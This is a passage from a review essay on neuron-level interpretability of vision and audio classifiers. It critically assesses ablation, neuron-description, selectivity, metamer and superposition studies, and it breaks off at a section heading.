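Removing 20 of the network's 512 units leaves it barely able to recognise a ski resort, but it does almost as well as before on scenes in general. If only those 20 units are kept, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as the full network but is close to useless for everything else. The results for other classes are much the same. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowers accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points.

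All 512 units are in the same layer, so depth can't explain why some matter more than others. Removing the 20 units lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the network as a whole doesn't depend on them.

None of the four top units is a ski-resort detector. The network recognises the scene by combining fairly high-level units, for things like mountains and houses, much as the first of the two invented alarm networks adds up its cues. So finding that a classifier adds up features doesn't show that it lacks concepts, and it matters more how abstract those features are. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, treated combining basic features and using high-level concepts as rival explanations of a classifier.

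Removing units doesn't settle whether the classifier relies on abstract concepts or low-level features. It shows that the "snow" unit affects the classification, but not that the unit detects snow. The unit might respond to any large white surface, and then the decision would depend partly on colour and texture. It is harder to explain a "house" unit by colour and texture alone.

Bau and colleagues also tested the network with all its units intact. They changed the pixels of a ski-resort photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 images attacked this way, the units that changed most were those the removal experiments had shown to be important for the old label or the new one.

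This is a second kind of evidence for the ranking. It is also evidence against the labels, because a "bed" unit that activates when the picture contains no bed must be responding at least partly to something else. An obvious possibility is the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found useful for classification.

### Ranking neurons by the words that describe them

The ski-resort test covers one kind of unit in one late layer, while *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compares kinds of neuron across a whole network. The paper's program, MILAN, writes a short description of each neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The paper counts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions in each description, then removes neurons in order, for example starting with those whose descriptions have the most adjectives, and takes out another 2% at each step. For comparison,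 it also removes neurons in five random orders.

Accuracy fell much faster when removal started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when it started with random neurons or those whose descriptions had many nouns. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined words with very different meanings, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than removing random neurons.

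Depth alone could explain the results for both adjectives and mixed descriptions. Neurons with adjectives are most common in the early layers, and every later layer takes its input from those. Morcos and colleagues had already found that removals in early layers did the most damage in all three of their networks. Neurons with mixed descriptions are most common in late layers, and removing them did the least harm. The result for adjectives therefore may not mean that ResNet-18 depends more on low-level features than on concepts, even if adjectives stand for properties such as "red" or "thin" and nouns stand for objects. Depth explains the result for prepositions less easily, since neurons with prepositions are most common in the middle layers.

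Early layers are also narrower. The ResNet-18 has 1,024 neurons in the layers that MILAN described, with 64 in the first and 512 in the last. Each 2% step removes about 20 neurons, which would be nearly a third of the first layer but only 4% of the last. A random order takes about half of its neurons from the last layer, so the random baseline does fairly little damage.

The trend towards nouns in later layers also appears in descriptions written by people, though it is much clearer in some networks than in others. In AlexNet, adjectives fall from 24.3% of the words for the first convolutional layer to 10.2% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 37.5% to 46.0%. In ResNet-152, adjectives fall only from 11.8% to 8.6%.

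Parts of speech are a loose guide to abstraction. MILAN described one neuron as "the edges of objects" and another as "dog noses". Both descriptions contain two nouns, but the first concerns a low-level feature and the second a part of an animal. The team also measured accuracy over all of ImageNet, and this kind of average hid the loss of accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels. If each object neuron matters to only a few of the 1,000 classes, removing it will barely change the average.

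Another experiment with MILAN is more convincing, because the team used its descriptions to predict a particular change in behaviour. They trained a new ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. It scored 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but 58.8% on images with random class names in the corner, most of them wrong. MILAN's descriptions of 300 neurons mentioned text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these neurons raised the lower score by 4.9 points, while removing neurons chosen by the same procedure from the whole network raised it by less than one point. A general dependence on early layers can't explain this improvement, because removing neurons would then lower accuracy. The network was relying on the written names, and the team used the descriptions to find some of the neurons involved.

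### Matching the neurons to be removed

A fairer version of the adjective test would match neurons by layer and activation size. For every neuron with adjectives in its description, the experimenter would pick another from the same layer with a similar average activation but no adjectives in its description. They would remove each group separately, repeat this with many different matches, and compare the damage both per class and on average. If removing the adjective neurons still did more damage, depth and activation size could not be the reason.

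Activation size matters because setting a neuron to zero is a bigger change if the neuron usually outputs 10 than if it usually outputs 0.1. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discussed Morcos and colleagues' result, suggested that activation size might predict a neuron's importance, which selectivity had failed to do.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, came closest to this control, though for selectivity rather than descriptions. They divided the neurons in each layer of AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101 into 16 groups of equal size, first splitting the layer into four bands by selectivity for a class, then splitting each band into four by average activation. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking.

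In all four networks, removing the neurons that were both most selective and most active harmed classification the most. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the ranking. Removing selective neurons with low activation had much less effect, which may be why earlier studies that ranked neurons by selectivity alone found so little effect.

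The match isn't exact, partly because Hayne and colleagues defined selectivity as the difference between two average activations rather than as a ratio, so highly active neurons can reach higher scores. The four activation groups also have different boundaries in each selectivity band. The comparison is fairly good evidence that activation matters among equally selective neurons, but weaker evidence that selectivity matters among equally active ones.

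Probes could identify a class very well from neurons that are active for everything except that class, yet removing those neurons had no effect on recognising it. If a neuron already outputs almost nothing for pictures of bookcases, setting it to zero can't change much on those pictures. A network might use the neuron's inactivity as evidence of a bookcase, and removing the neuron would not reveal this.

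Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used an AlexNet trained on unlabelled photographs, with an output layer added afterwards to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a separate set of pictures, they found neurons selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and then removed each group from the whole network. For comparison, they chose random neurons, matching the number of selective ones in each layer.

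Removing the face units cut top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes with the largest drops, which included several dog breeds. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The more strongly a class activated a group of units, the more its accuracy fell when they were removed (the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57). This correlation was close to zero for the random groups, so the number of units removed from each layer doesn't explain the pattern. However, the random groups were not matched for activation size.

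The oddest result came from removing the "word" units, which did the most harm to the classification of insects, along with objects such as padlocks and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNet contains few written words, or because insects and letters both consist of thin lines. If the second explanation is right, these units detect a low-level feature that words happen to have, and their label came from the pictures used to find them. Checking which classes become harder to classify after removal can therefore correct a label as well as confirm it.

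*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies such comparisons to a vision transformer by removing attention heads, the components that pass information between image patches. Removing the heads linked to gender improved accuracy more than removing random heads from the same layers. As with the bed unit, the effect was much larger on some individual classes than on the average. Average accuracy over 19 occupations rose from 58.1% to 58.7%, while accuracy on doctors rose by 7.6 points and accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4. The heads had apparently made the model more likely to label pictures of female doctors as "nurse".

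In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing groups of connected neurons that the paper's method had linked to a concept lowered a CLIP vision transformer's accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81 points. The random neurons were matched only in number, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concept and how much to layer or activation size. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for sound and found that class-specific neurons matter more than random ones.

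### Replacement values, backups and measures of damage

Switching a neuron off by setting it to zero may give later layers a value they never normally receive. The damage then comes partly from this unusual input rather than from the missing information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives to zero, including the neuron's average activation, its activation on another randomly chosen input, and a constant chosen to minimize the damage.

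Whether setting a neuron to zero or to its average output disrupts a network less depends on the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero was more disruptive in language models. Morcos and colleagues found the reverse in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because many neurons in such networks output zero for most images. If a neuron outputs 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest, its average is 1. Setting it to zero changes its output on a tenth of the images, while setting it to 1 changes its output on all of them. For a neuron that always outputs between 9 and 11, using the average would be much less disruptive than using zero.

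Some recent studies of vision transformers use the average but skip the removal. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) estimates the effect of replacing a unit's activation h with its average h̄ as

|∂z/∂h × (h − h̄)|

where z is the network's score for a class and ∂z/∂h is how fast that score changes as h changes. This is quick to compute for thousands of units, but it is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two values.

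Backup neurons, like the duplicate in the alarm example, are a bigger problem for concluding that a neuron doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues got around this by removing, one after another, the units whose removal hurt a class most. Removing five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units barely changed it.

Large models can have a great many backup neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested models that describe pictures in words. In one of them, the image network could no longer recognize what a picture showed only after researchers switched off between 8% and 26% of its neurons. Switching off 0.33% to 1.63% of the neurons in the small component that passes visual information to the language model was enough to cause the same failure.

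Training affects how widely information is spread across neurons. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, single units in that layer mattered much less to particular classes, and fewer of them matched concepts. Units in the layer before it mattered more. The network was only two points less accurate, so networks with similar accuracy can differ considerably in which neurons matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later.

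Even for a fixed network, "important" can mean several things. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared three meanings for single connections between neurons, rather than whole neurons. They asked whether removing large weights reduced accuracy the most, whether disturbing them did more harm than disturbing random weights, and whether the network could recover from losing them after retraining.

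The top 10% of connections by weight overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% that did the most damage when removed individually, where chance would give about 10%. Yet disturbing the top 10% by weight together cut accuracy by 45 to 80% under some kinds of disturbance, compared with 3 to 7% for random connections. After retraining, the network recovered almost fully from most losses within the top 10%, but not from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. If important connections are those whose loss retraining can't repair, very few are important. Bau and colleagues did no retraining, so their 20 units are the ones the trained network uses to recognise ski resorts, and it might have learned to manage without them.

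## Neuron studies of audio classifiers

The claim that audio classifiers work by combining basic acoustic features comes from a removal experiment similar to those on images. Wu and colleagues used programs to write a description of every neuron in a sound classifier. They then removed neurons whose descriptions contained certain kinds of adjective and measured the fall in accuracy. The conclusions this experiment can support depend on how well the descriptions fit the neurons and on which neurons were selected by their adjectives.

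### From recordings to adjectives

The classifier was an Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), whose input is a chart of a sound's frequencies over time. It was trained on labelled recordings from AudioSet, a large collection of sounds, and then on ESC-50, which has 2,000 recordings in 50 classes such as "cow", "water drops" and "glass breaking". It classified 95.0% of the ESC-50 test recordings correctly.

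The method, Audio Network Dissection, describes a neuron in five steps.

1. SALMONN, a language model that accepts sound as input, writes a caption for every ESC-50 recording.
2. The program finds the five recordings that activate the neuron most and the five that activate it least.
3. Another language model, Llama-2, summarises what the captions in each group have in common.
4. The program deletes any point in the "most" summary that closely resembles a point in the "least" summary. If both groups have no background noise, for example, then a lack of noise can't explain the neuron's response.
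5. A grammar program picks out the adjectives that remain, and Llama-2 rejects any that cannot describe a sound.

For one neuron, the top five recordings were three of breaking glass, one of water drops and one of a mouse click. The summary mentioned loud and intense sounds, high-pitched sounds, breaking or tapping, and short duration. It also suggested that the recordings could add drama to a film. A person might have said that the neuron responds to sudden cracks and clicks. Reducing the summary to its adjectives keeps "loud" and "high-pitched" but loses the connection to breaking glass.

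The captions and summaries also contain mistakes. Another neuron's summary included a croaking frog, although its top recordings were of church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and, twice, people clapping.

### How well the descriptions fit

Like Kopf and colleagues, Wu and colleagues checked their method on output neurons. They used the part of the method that chooses a neuron's name from a list, which scores how well each recording's caption matches each class name and picks the name whose scores best follow the neuron's activations. It named all 50 of AST's output neurons correctly.

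That was the best of five ways to compare scores with activations. The worst named 2% of the neurons correctly, the same rate as guessing among 50 names. A bigger problem is that the adjectives come from a different part of the method, so even a perfect score here would provide little evidence about them.

For hidden neurons, Wu and colleagues first tried paid online workers, found their answers unsatisfactory, and then did the rating themselves. For each of 120 neurons, ten from each layer, they listened to the top five recordings and rated from 1 to 5 whether the description fitted most of them. The summaries averaged 3.49, compared with 3.24 for the best method that chose names from a list. The score is modest, and the raters had an interest in the result. As with MILAN, they judged each description by the same few examples that had produced it, here five recordings out of 2,000.

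The best check on the adjectives compared the neurons' top recordings. Neurons with "loud" in their descriptions had louder top recordings than other neurons. Neurons described as "high-pitched" tended to have top recordings with higher frequencies, though the difference was less clear. At least on average, then, these two words describe the recordings roughly correctly.

### The experiment behind the claim

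Wu and colleagues removed between 2% and 10% of AST's neurons at a time, starting with those whose summaries had the most words of one kind, such as adjectives or nouns. Removing the neurons with the most adjectives did not consistently do more damage than removing random ones. Removing those with the most nouns did more damage than random removal at 4%, 6% and 8%, but less at 2% and 10%.

They then split the adjectives into basic ones ("high-pitched", "high-quality", "clear" and "loud") and high-level ones (all the others, including "dramatic" and "repetitive"). Removing the neurons with the largest number of basic adjectives always lowered accuracy more than removing those with the largest number of high-level ones. The gap was largest, at just over ten percentage points, when they removed 10% of the neurons.

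Removing the "basic" neurons did only slightly more damage than removing random ones, and at 2% it did no more. If it did two points more damage than random removal at 10%, then removing the "high-level" neurons must have done at least eight points less. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore seems to come from the "high-level" neurons being unusually unimportant, rather than from the "basic" neurons being unusually important.

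That is worth knowing about neurons whose descriptions mention drama, but it doesn't show whether AST uses abstract concepts. An internal category such as "alarm" or "dog" would appear in a description as a noun. The experiment instead compared loudness and pitch with a "high-level" group of moods and miscellaneous terms, and neither group represents sound categories. The noun experiment comes closer to testing whether AST uses such categories, but its result was mixed.

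The "basic" group has problems too. "High-quality" describes a recording rather than the sound in it, and "clear" often does the same. "Loud" appears in the descriptions of 22,612 of the 55,346 neurons (41%), so it does little to pick out the ones that matter.

### Why "a combination" does not follow

In a further test, Wu and colleagues removed only the neurons with one basic adjective, such as "loud", and found much less damage than when they removed the neurons with the most basic adjectives. They concluded that the network relies on several basic features together more than on any single one.

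For "loud", though, far more neurons qualified than the 10 per cent of the network (about 5,500 neurons) they could remove, so they removed a random quarter of the "loud" neurons and left the rest in place. That is a poor test of whether the network needs information about loudness. For rarer words, fewer neurons than the target percentage may have qualified, in which case we would expect less damage.

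The larger difficulty is that a neuron described by several basic adjectives may be a category neuron. For example, the top five recordings for the alarm neuron in the invented network B would all be alarms. Audio Network Dissection would probably describe this neuron as "loud", "high-pitched" and "clear", which would put it near the top of the "basic" list. Removing it would stop the network from recognising alarms, and the experimenter would record this as evidence for basic features. So we should expect this result whether AST adds up acoustic cues or has a dedicated neuron for each category.

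Layer depth is also a problem, as it was in MILAN's removal experiment on images, because the number of adjectives per neuron in AST falls from the early layers to the late ones, and Wu and colleagues did not match the neurons by layer. They ran the test on only one network and one dataset.

The evidence supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. When AST identifies the source of a sound, it depends more on neurons whose descriptions mention loudness, pitch and clarity than on those whose descriptions mention moods and similar qualities. Wu and colleagues wrote that their conclusion applies particularly to "entity classification", meaning tasks where the label names what made the sound. A network that sorts music by mood might well depend on the "dramatic" neurons.

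### Removing neurons by the sound they name

Another experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to sound categories, although Wu and colleagues presented it as a way to make a network forget a sound. For each of the 50 classes, such as "water drops", they removed every neuron whose summary named the class, then measured how much the network's confidence fell for that class and for the other 49.

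The classifiers studied included two versions of BEATs, a transformer that had learned from AudioSet without labels by predicting hidden parts of each sound. Training on the ESC-50 labels then updated all the layers in the fine-tuned version, but only a new output layer in the frozen version.

| Network and choice of neurons | Average number removed | Fall in confidence, chosen class | Fall in confidence, other classes |
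|---|---|---|---|
| AST, summary names the class | 2,808 | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| AST, class is among the three best matches from a list | 3,317 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| AST, random | 3,000 | 13.52 | 13.48 |
| BEATs fine-tuned, summary names the class | 2,677 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| BEATs frozen, summary names the class | 2,906 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In AST and the fine-tuned BEATs, removing the neurons whose summaries named a sound reduced confidence in that sound more than in others. This is some evidence that the networks contain neurons with a particular role in recognising certain sounds. The effect in AST is not very selective, since confidence in the other sounds fell nearly two-thirds as much. Removing random neurons from AST reduced confidence even in the named sound more than removing the selected neurons did, perhaps because the random neurons came from more sensitive layers.

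Testing a method on output neurons may not show whether it works on hidden neurons. In the second row of the table, choosing names from a list worked perfectly on output neurons, but the hidden neurons it picked out for a class had no special importance for that class.

When Wu and colleagues removed the "water drops" neurons from the fine-tuned BEATs network, it also became much worse at recognising "toilet flush" and "pouring water". The neurons might represent water as a category or respond to splashing and trickling, which all three sounds share. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need splashing or trickling sounds that don't come from water, and water sounds that lack those features.

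### Training with and without labels

Wu and colleagues also asked how training affects what neurons respond to. They sorted all the caption sentences into 11 groups by meaning. One group was mostly about ringing, bells and alarms, and another was about engines and traffic. They called a neuron interpretable if at least four of its top five recordings had captions with a sentence from the same group.

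In AST, the share of uninterpretable neurons fell from the early layers to the late ones. In the frozen BEATs it stayed about the same, and the fine-tuned BEATs was in between. The pattern was the same on GTZAN, a collection of music in ten genres, but the networks had fewer uninterpretable neurons.

The comparison between the two versions of BEATs is the most useful because both began with the same self-supervised training. Training every layer on labels made neurons in later layers respond to sounds that had more in common. The comparison with AST is less useful because AST differs from BEATs in both design and training.

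The paper's explanation is that self-supervised training encourages polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, "for exploring high-level features". The experiment supports the link to polysemantic neurons better than the link to high-level features, since it didn't measure whether those neurons represent anything high-level. A neuron may also look polysemantic only because the captions leave out the property it responds to. If it responds to five recordings with the same rhythm and no caption mentions rhythm, it will count as uninterpretable.

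The adjective counts are harder to interpret because a low count can't be good evidence for both of the conclusions Wu and colleagues drew from it. They took the falling number of adjectives in AST's later layers as a sign that those neurons respond to a narrower range of features. The frozen BEATs had few adjectives in every layer, and they took this as a sign that its neurons respond to sounds with little in common. The test with groups of sentences is more convincing because it directly measures whether the captions have something in common.

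It also seems to conflict with the paper's main claim that the network doesn't use types of sound. If a late neuron in AST responds mostly to recordings of bells and alarms, it might be detecting that type of sound or just a steady high pitch, and the captions don't show which.

### Measuring selectivity without captions

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* uses the labels that come with the recordings instead of captions. It compares two transformers of identical design. One, M2D, learned by predicting hidden parts of sounds, and the other learned from AudioSet's labels. Each has 36,864 neurons in the layers the study examined.

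For each neuron and each class c, the team found P_c, the share of the class's recordings for which the neuron's activation was above zero. They divided each P_c by the sum over all classes, to get proportions p_c that add up to 1, and then computed the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is 0 if only one class activates the neuron. With 50 classes, it reaches its maximum of about 3.91 (using natural logarithms) if every class activates the neuron equally often. The team discarded neurons that were rarely active, kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and assigned these to the classes that activated them most often.

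Like the precision measure that Gale and colleagues criticised, entropy depends more on how rarely a neuron responds to other classes than on how often it responds to its own. A neuron that is active for 90% of dog recordings and 10% of recordings in each of 49 other classes has an entropy of 3.72, close to the maximum. A neuron that is active for 20% of dog recordings and nothing else has an entropy of 0, although it misses most dogs. The team's last step partly corrects this by favouring neurons that respond often to their class. But the cut-offs are relative, so the method will always find some "class-specific" neurons, even in a network where no neuron is very selective.

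Across eight collections of environmental sounds, speech and music, the self-supervised network had class-specific neurons for nearly 100% of classes on average, and the supervised network had them for 87%. Most of the difference came from a few collections. In one that sorted speakers by gender and nationality, the supervised network had them for only 49% of classes. In ESC-50, it had them for 94% of classes and the self-supervised network for 98%, a difference of two classes.

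This result and the finding that self-supervised networks have less interpretable neurons can both be true. Wu and colleagues counted how many neurons, out of all of them, respond to similar sounds, whereas the entropy study covered only the most selective few per cent. A network could have many neurons that respond to sounds with no obvious pattern and still have a small selective group for almost every class. The two studies also used different self-supervised networks.

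### Coughs, dogs and shared neurons

If a network had a neuron for coughing as a category, that neuron should respond to coughs in any collection of recordings. The team tested this with ESC-50 and GISE-51, which have several classes in common. For each pair of classes, they divided the number of neurons assigned to both by the number assigned to at least one.

The overlap was generally low, even for classes with the same meaning. Neurons for "toilet flush" and "laughter" overlapped more than most. But the neurons for "cough" overlapped more with those for "dog" than with those for "coughing", and the neurons for "train" overlapped more with those for "wind". The team suggests that some coughs sound like barks and that recordings of trains often have wind in the background.

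This is probably the best neuron-level evidence that audio networks rely on basic features, stronger than the adjective experiment. A "cough" neuron that doesn't generalize to other coughs but responds to dogs is tracking something about the sound rather than its source. However, the evidence covers only the most selective neurons, and a pattern across many neurons could still represent coughing in both collections.

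The other results support the same conclusion. In both networks, neurons for a musical octave carried over between two collections of notes synthesized by different methods. In speech, neurons for anger overlapped with those for happiness, and both emotions tend to make a voice energetic. Neurons for a speaker's gender carried over between two speech collections, but only in the self-supervised network. Gender is a category, but it is closely tied to vocal pitch, so the team's description of such neurons as sensitive to acoustic similarity seems right.

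To test whether the neurons matter, the team set some of them to zero. Removing the 22 that anger and happiness shared reduced accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. In the music experiment, the network had classified all the classical and jazz recordings correctly before the team removed the 26 neurons that these genres shared. The team reports that accuracy then improved for country and pop, but mentions no loss for classical or jazz. The neurons clearly affected the network's answers, but the network apparently did not need them to recognise classical or jazz. The team did not match the random neurons by layer or activation size in either experiment.

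### When every available label is acoustic

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, labelled neurons with combinations of measured properties. Their two networks were much simpler than AST. Each took 57 acoustic measurements of a three-second clip, such as average energy and tempo, and passed them through three hidden layers, the last with 32 neurons. One network distinguished five genres with 94% accuracy, and the other distinguished five instruments with 81% accuracy.

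Das and Hitzler converted the measurements into tags. They tagged clips in the top quarter for energy as "loud" and those in the bottom quarter as "soft", and tagged brightness, noisiness and other properties in the same way. For each neuron, a program searched for the logical combination of tags that best separated strongly activating clips from weakly activating ones. It found combinations such as "noisy and soft" and "bright and not rich". Das and Hitzler accepted a combination as the neuron's label if at least half of the new clips that fitted it activated the neuron strongly. They then tested whether the clips that fitted the label activated the neuron more than other clips did.

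Only seven of the 32 neurons in the genre network and nine of the 32 in the instrument network passed both tests. Every label is acoustic because the list of possible labels contains nothing else, so the study can't show that the networks lack concepts. The networks' only inputs are acoustic measurements, yet short acoustic descriptions fitted fewer than a third of the neurons in their last hidden layer. A neuron without a simple acoustic label therefore doesn't necessarily represent something abstract, since it may just compute a complicated mixture of measurements.

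Whether a label was acceptable depended on percentages calculated from ten clips per neuron, so the result could easily have been different for some neurons. The genre network was also trained on GTZAN, and *The GTZAN dataset* (2013) discusses the dataset's faults and how they affect evaluation.

### Voices that disagree with their words

Researchers can also alter the sound, as they do with images, instead of describing neurons. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used what amounts to a cue-conflict test for speech. It tested audio-language models, in which one network processes the sound and a language model uses the result to answer questions. In each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, the voice had one property, such as an emotion or age, and the spoken words implied another.

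Three open models chose the answer that the words implied 64 to 77% of the time, and the answer that matched the voice only 8 to 21% of the time. If we ignore all other answers, as the shape-bias formula does, the models followed the words in roughly 75 to 91% of cases. They did so even when the question was about how the voice sounded. Networks that process sound therefore do not always rely on basic acoustic features. These models are not ordinary classifiers, though, and a language model trained on text would be expected to favour words.

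The models contained at least some of the information about the voice. Huang and colleagues looked for neurons in the sound-processing network whose highest activation was greater for the recording than for random noise, and multiplied the activations of the top-scoring ones. In one model, Audio-Flamingo-3, this raised accuracy from 13.1% to 38.8%. Doing the same to neurons in the language model raised it only to 13.5%.

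A stronger response to speech than to noise does not justify the name "acoustic neurons", because a neuron that detects a spoken word would respond the same way. The treatment also did not always help. In another model, Kimi-Audio, accuracy at recognising the emotion in the voice fell from 83.5% to 18.0%.

### A waltz recognised by its tempo

The best-known warning in music research against trusting accuracy draws on Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to involuntary movements by his questioners. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) uses "horse" for any system that appears to solve a problem but is actually doing something else.

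Sturm tested a neural network that sorted ballroom music into seven dances. The recordings came from a collection that other researchers had created to test whether programs could learn rhythmic patterns. The network classified 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. Sturm then changed the speed of each of the 190 in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the network gave a wrong answer. Changes of 6% or less were enough to reduce its accuracy to chance. Changing the pitch by up to 16% without changing the speed had little effect.

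A speed change of 6% leaves the rhythmic pattern intact, so the network was evidently relying on something close to tempo. Sturm looked for the most harmful change to each recording, so an arbitrary change of 6% would do less damage, but other tests also pointed to tempo. When he played the network evenly spaced bursts of noise, which have no dance rhythm, it confidently named different dances depending on how fast the bursts came. Emphasising every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make it favour "waltz". It labelled every cha-cha test recording "rumba" when he adjusted the tempo to about 96 beats per minute, and "tango" at about 130.

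Tempo could do this because it predicted the label so well in the training data. A simple program that used only tempo reached similar accuracy once Sturm halved or doubled the tempo for some of the dances. Researchers build the same kind of shortcut into artificial datasets on purpose, but nobody had intended this one.

Although dance competitions have official tempo ranges, Sturm argues that tempo is not a good cue here, because the collection was meant to test the recognition of rhythmic patterns and some of its recordings fall outside those ranges. A stronger reservation about the experiment is that the network's input consisted only of measurements of how a sound repeats over time, so it could not have used melody or instruments. The experiment shows which of the available cues the network used, but not which cues a network given the full sound would have used.

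Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings and showed that a genre classifier can depend on the exact frequency to which the musicians tuned, which has nothing to do with genre.

Audio Network Dissection would probably have missed both shortcuts. A caption might call a piece of music fast, but it is unlikely to give the tempo to within 6% or to mention the tuning.

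### Noise that a network classifies as a word

Horse tests look for irrelevant changes that alter a network's answer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead looked for changes that should affect a network but don't. They tested image networks and two convolutional networks that recognised which of 793 words a person was saying.

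A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen layer. To make one, a program records the layer's activations for a spoken word, then adjusts random noise until its activations match. Later layers depend only on that layer, so their activations match too, and the network gives the same answer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random recordings' activations match each other, and if the network still chose the same word.

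People could recognise the words in metamers from early layers, but recognition fell sharply for late layers, whose metamers sounded like noise. Image networks gave the same result, with recognition near chance for the last layers. So did image networks trained with self-supervision and those trained on images with painted textures.

The late layers of these networks ignore many differences between sounds, as an abstract representation of a word should. But such a representation should also distinguish a word from something that no listener would call a word, and metamers show that these layers respond to both in the same way.

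This result doesn't fit either side of the dispute very well. If the late layers simply recorded properties that people notice, such as loudness and pitch, metamers matched to those layers should sound more like the original. If the layers represented words as people do, the metamers should be recognisable as words. Because a metamer matches the response of every neuron in the layer, a late neuron labelled "dog" or "loud" would respond as strongly to a burst of apparent noise as to the original recording. Testing only natural recordings would not reveal this.

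Metamers are artificial, so a network that fails the metamer test because it ignores unusual differences may still distinguish natural sounds sensibly. Passing would not prove much either, since, as Feather and colleagues point out, a network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly.

Much of what each network ignores seems to be specific to that network, since other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, especially in the audio networks when training applied the misleading changes to the frequency chart rather than to the raw sound. Even then, many late-layer metamers remained unrecognisable. For images, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several convolutional networks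 at once can look natural and recognisable, even when they match late layers.

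## Directions, sparse features and circuits in image and audio models

Labelling and removal experiments usually study single neurons, which may be the wrong unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a feature shared by cats and cars. The neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so neither "cat" nor "car" is a correct label for it.

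### More features than neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons, with activations n₁ and n₂. A cat activates only the first, a car activates only the second, and a bird activates both. Three neurons in the next layer compute the last three columns of the table.

| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Cat: max(0, n₁ − n₂) | Car: max(0, n₂ − n₁) | Bird: max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
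|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons in the first layer look mixed. Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and birds, so if the three things are equally common, its precision is 50% for either one, below the 75% required of an object detector. Yet the next layer can identify each thing perfectly when it appears alone. Removing neuron 1 would also give a confusing result, because the network would miss cats and classify birds as cars. The clean features here are directions, or weighted combinations of neurons. The direction for "bird", for example, weights the two neurons equally.

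The last row shows the drawback of superposition: a cat and a car together look exactly like a bird. If each of the three appears independently in half of all pictures, a cat and a car without a bird are as common as a bird alone. If each appears in 1% of pictures, a bird alone is 99 times as common. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are rarely active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their small network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

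h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W and b are the numbers that training adjusts. In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features of varying importance with five numbers. When the features were usually active, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A version that did not set negative values to zero never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks.

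Evidence that superposition harms a real vision model is weaker. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) ran a CLIP vision transformer on 500 artificial pictures of coloured shapes. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in the network's output, but the correlation was weak. Visual similarity could explain it without superposition. Pentagons and hexagons, for example, look alike, so they might activate the same neurons and be easy to confuse.

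### How a car detector is built

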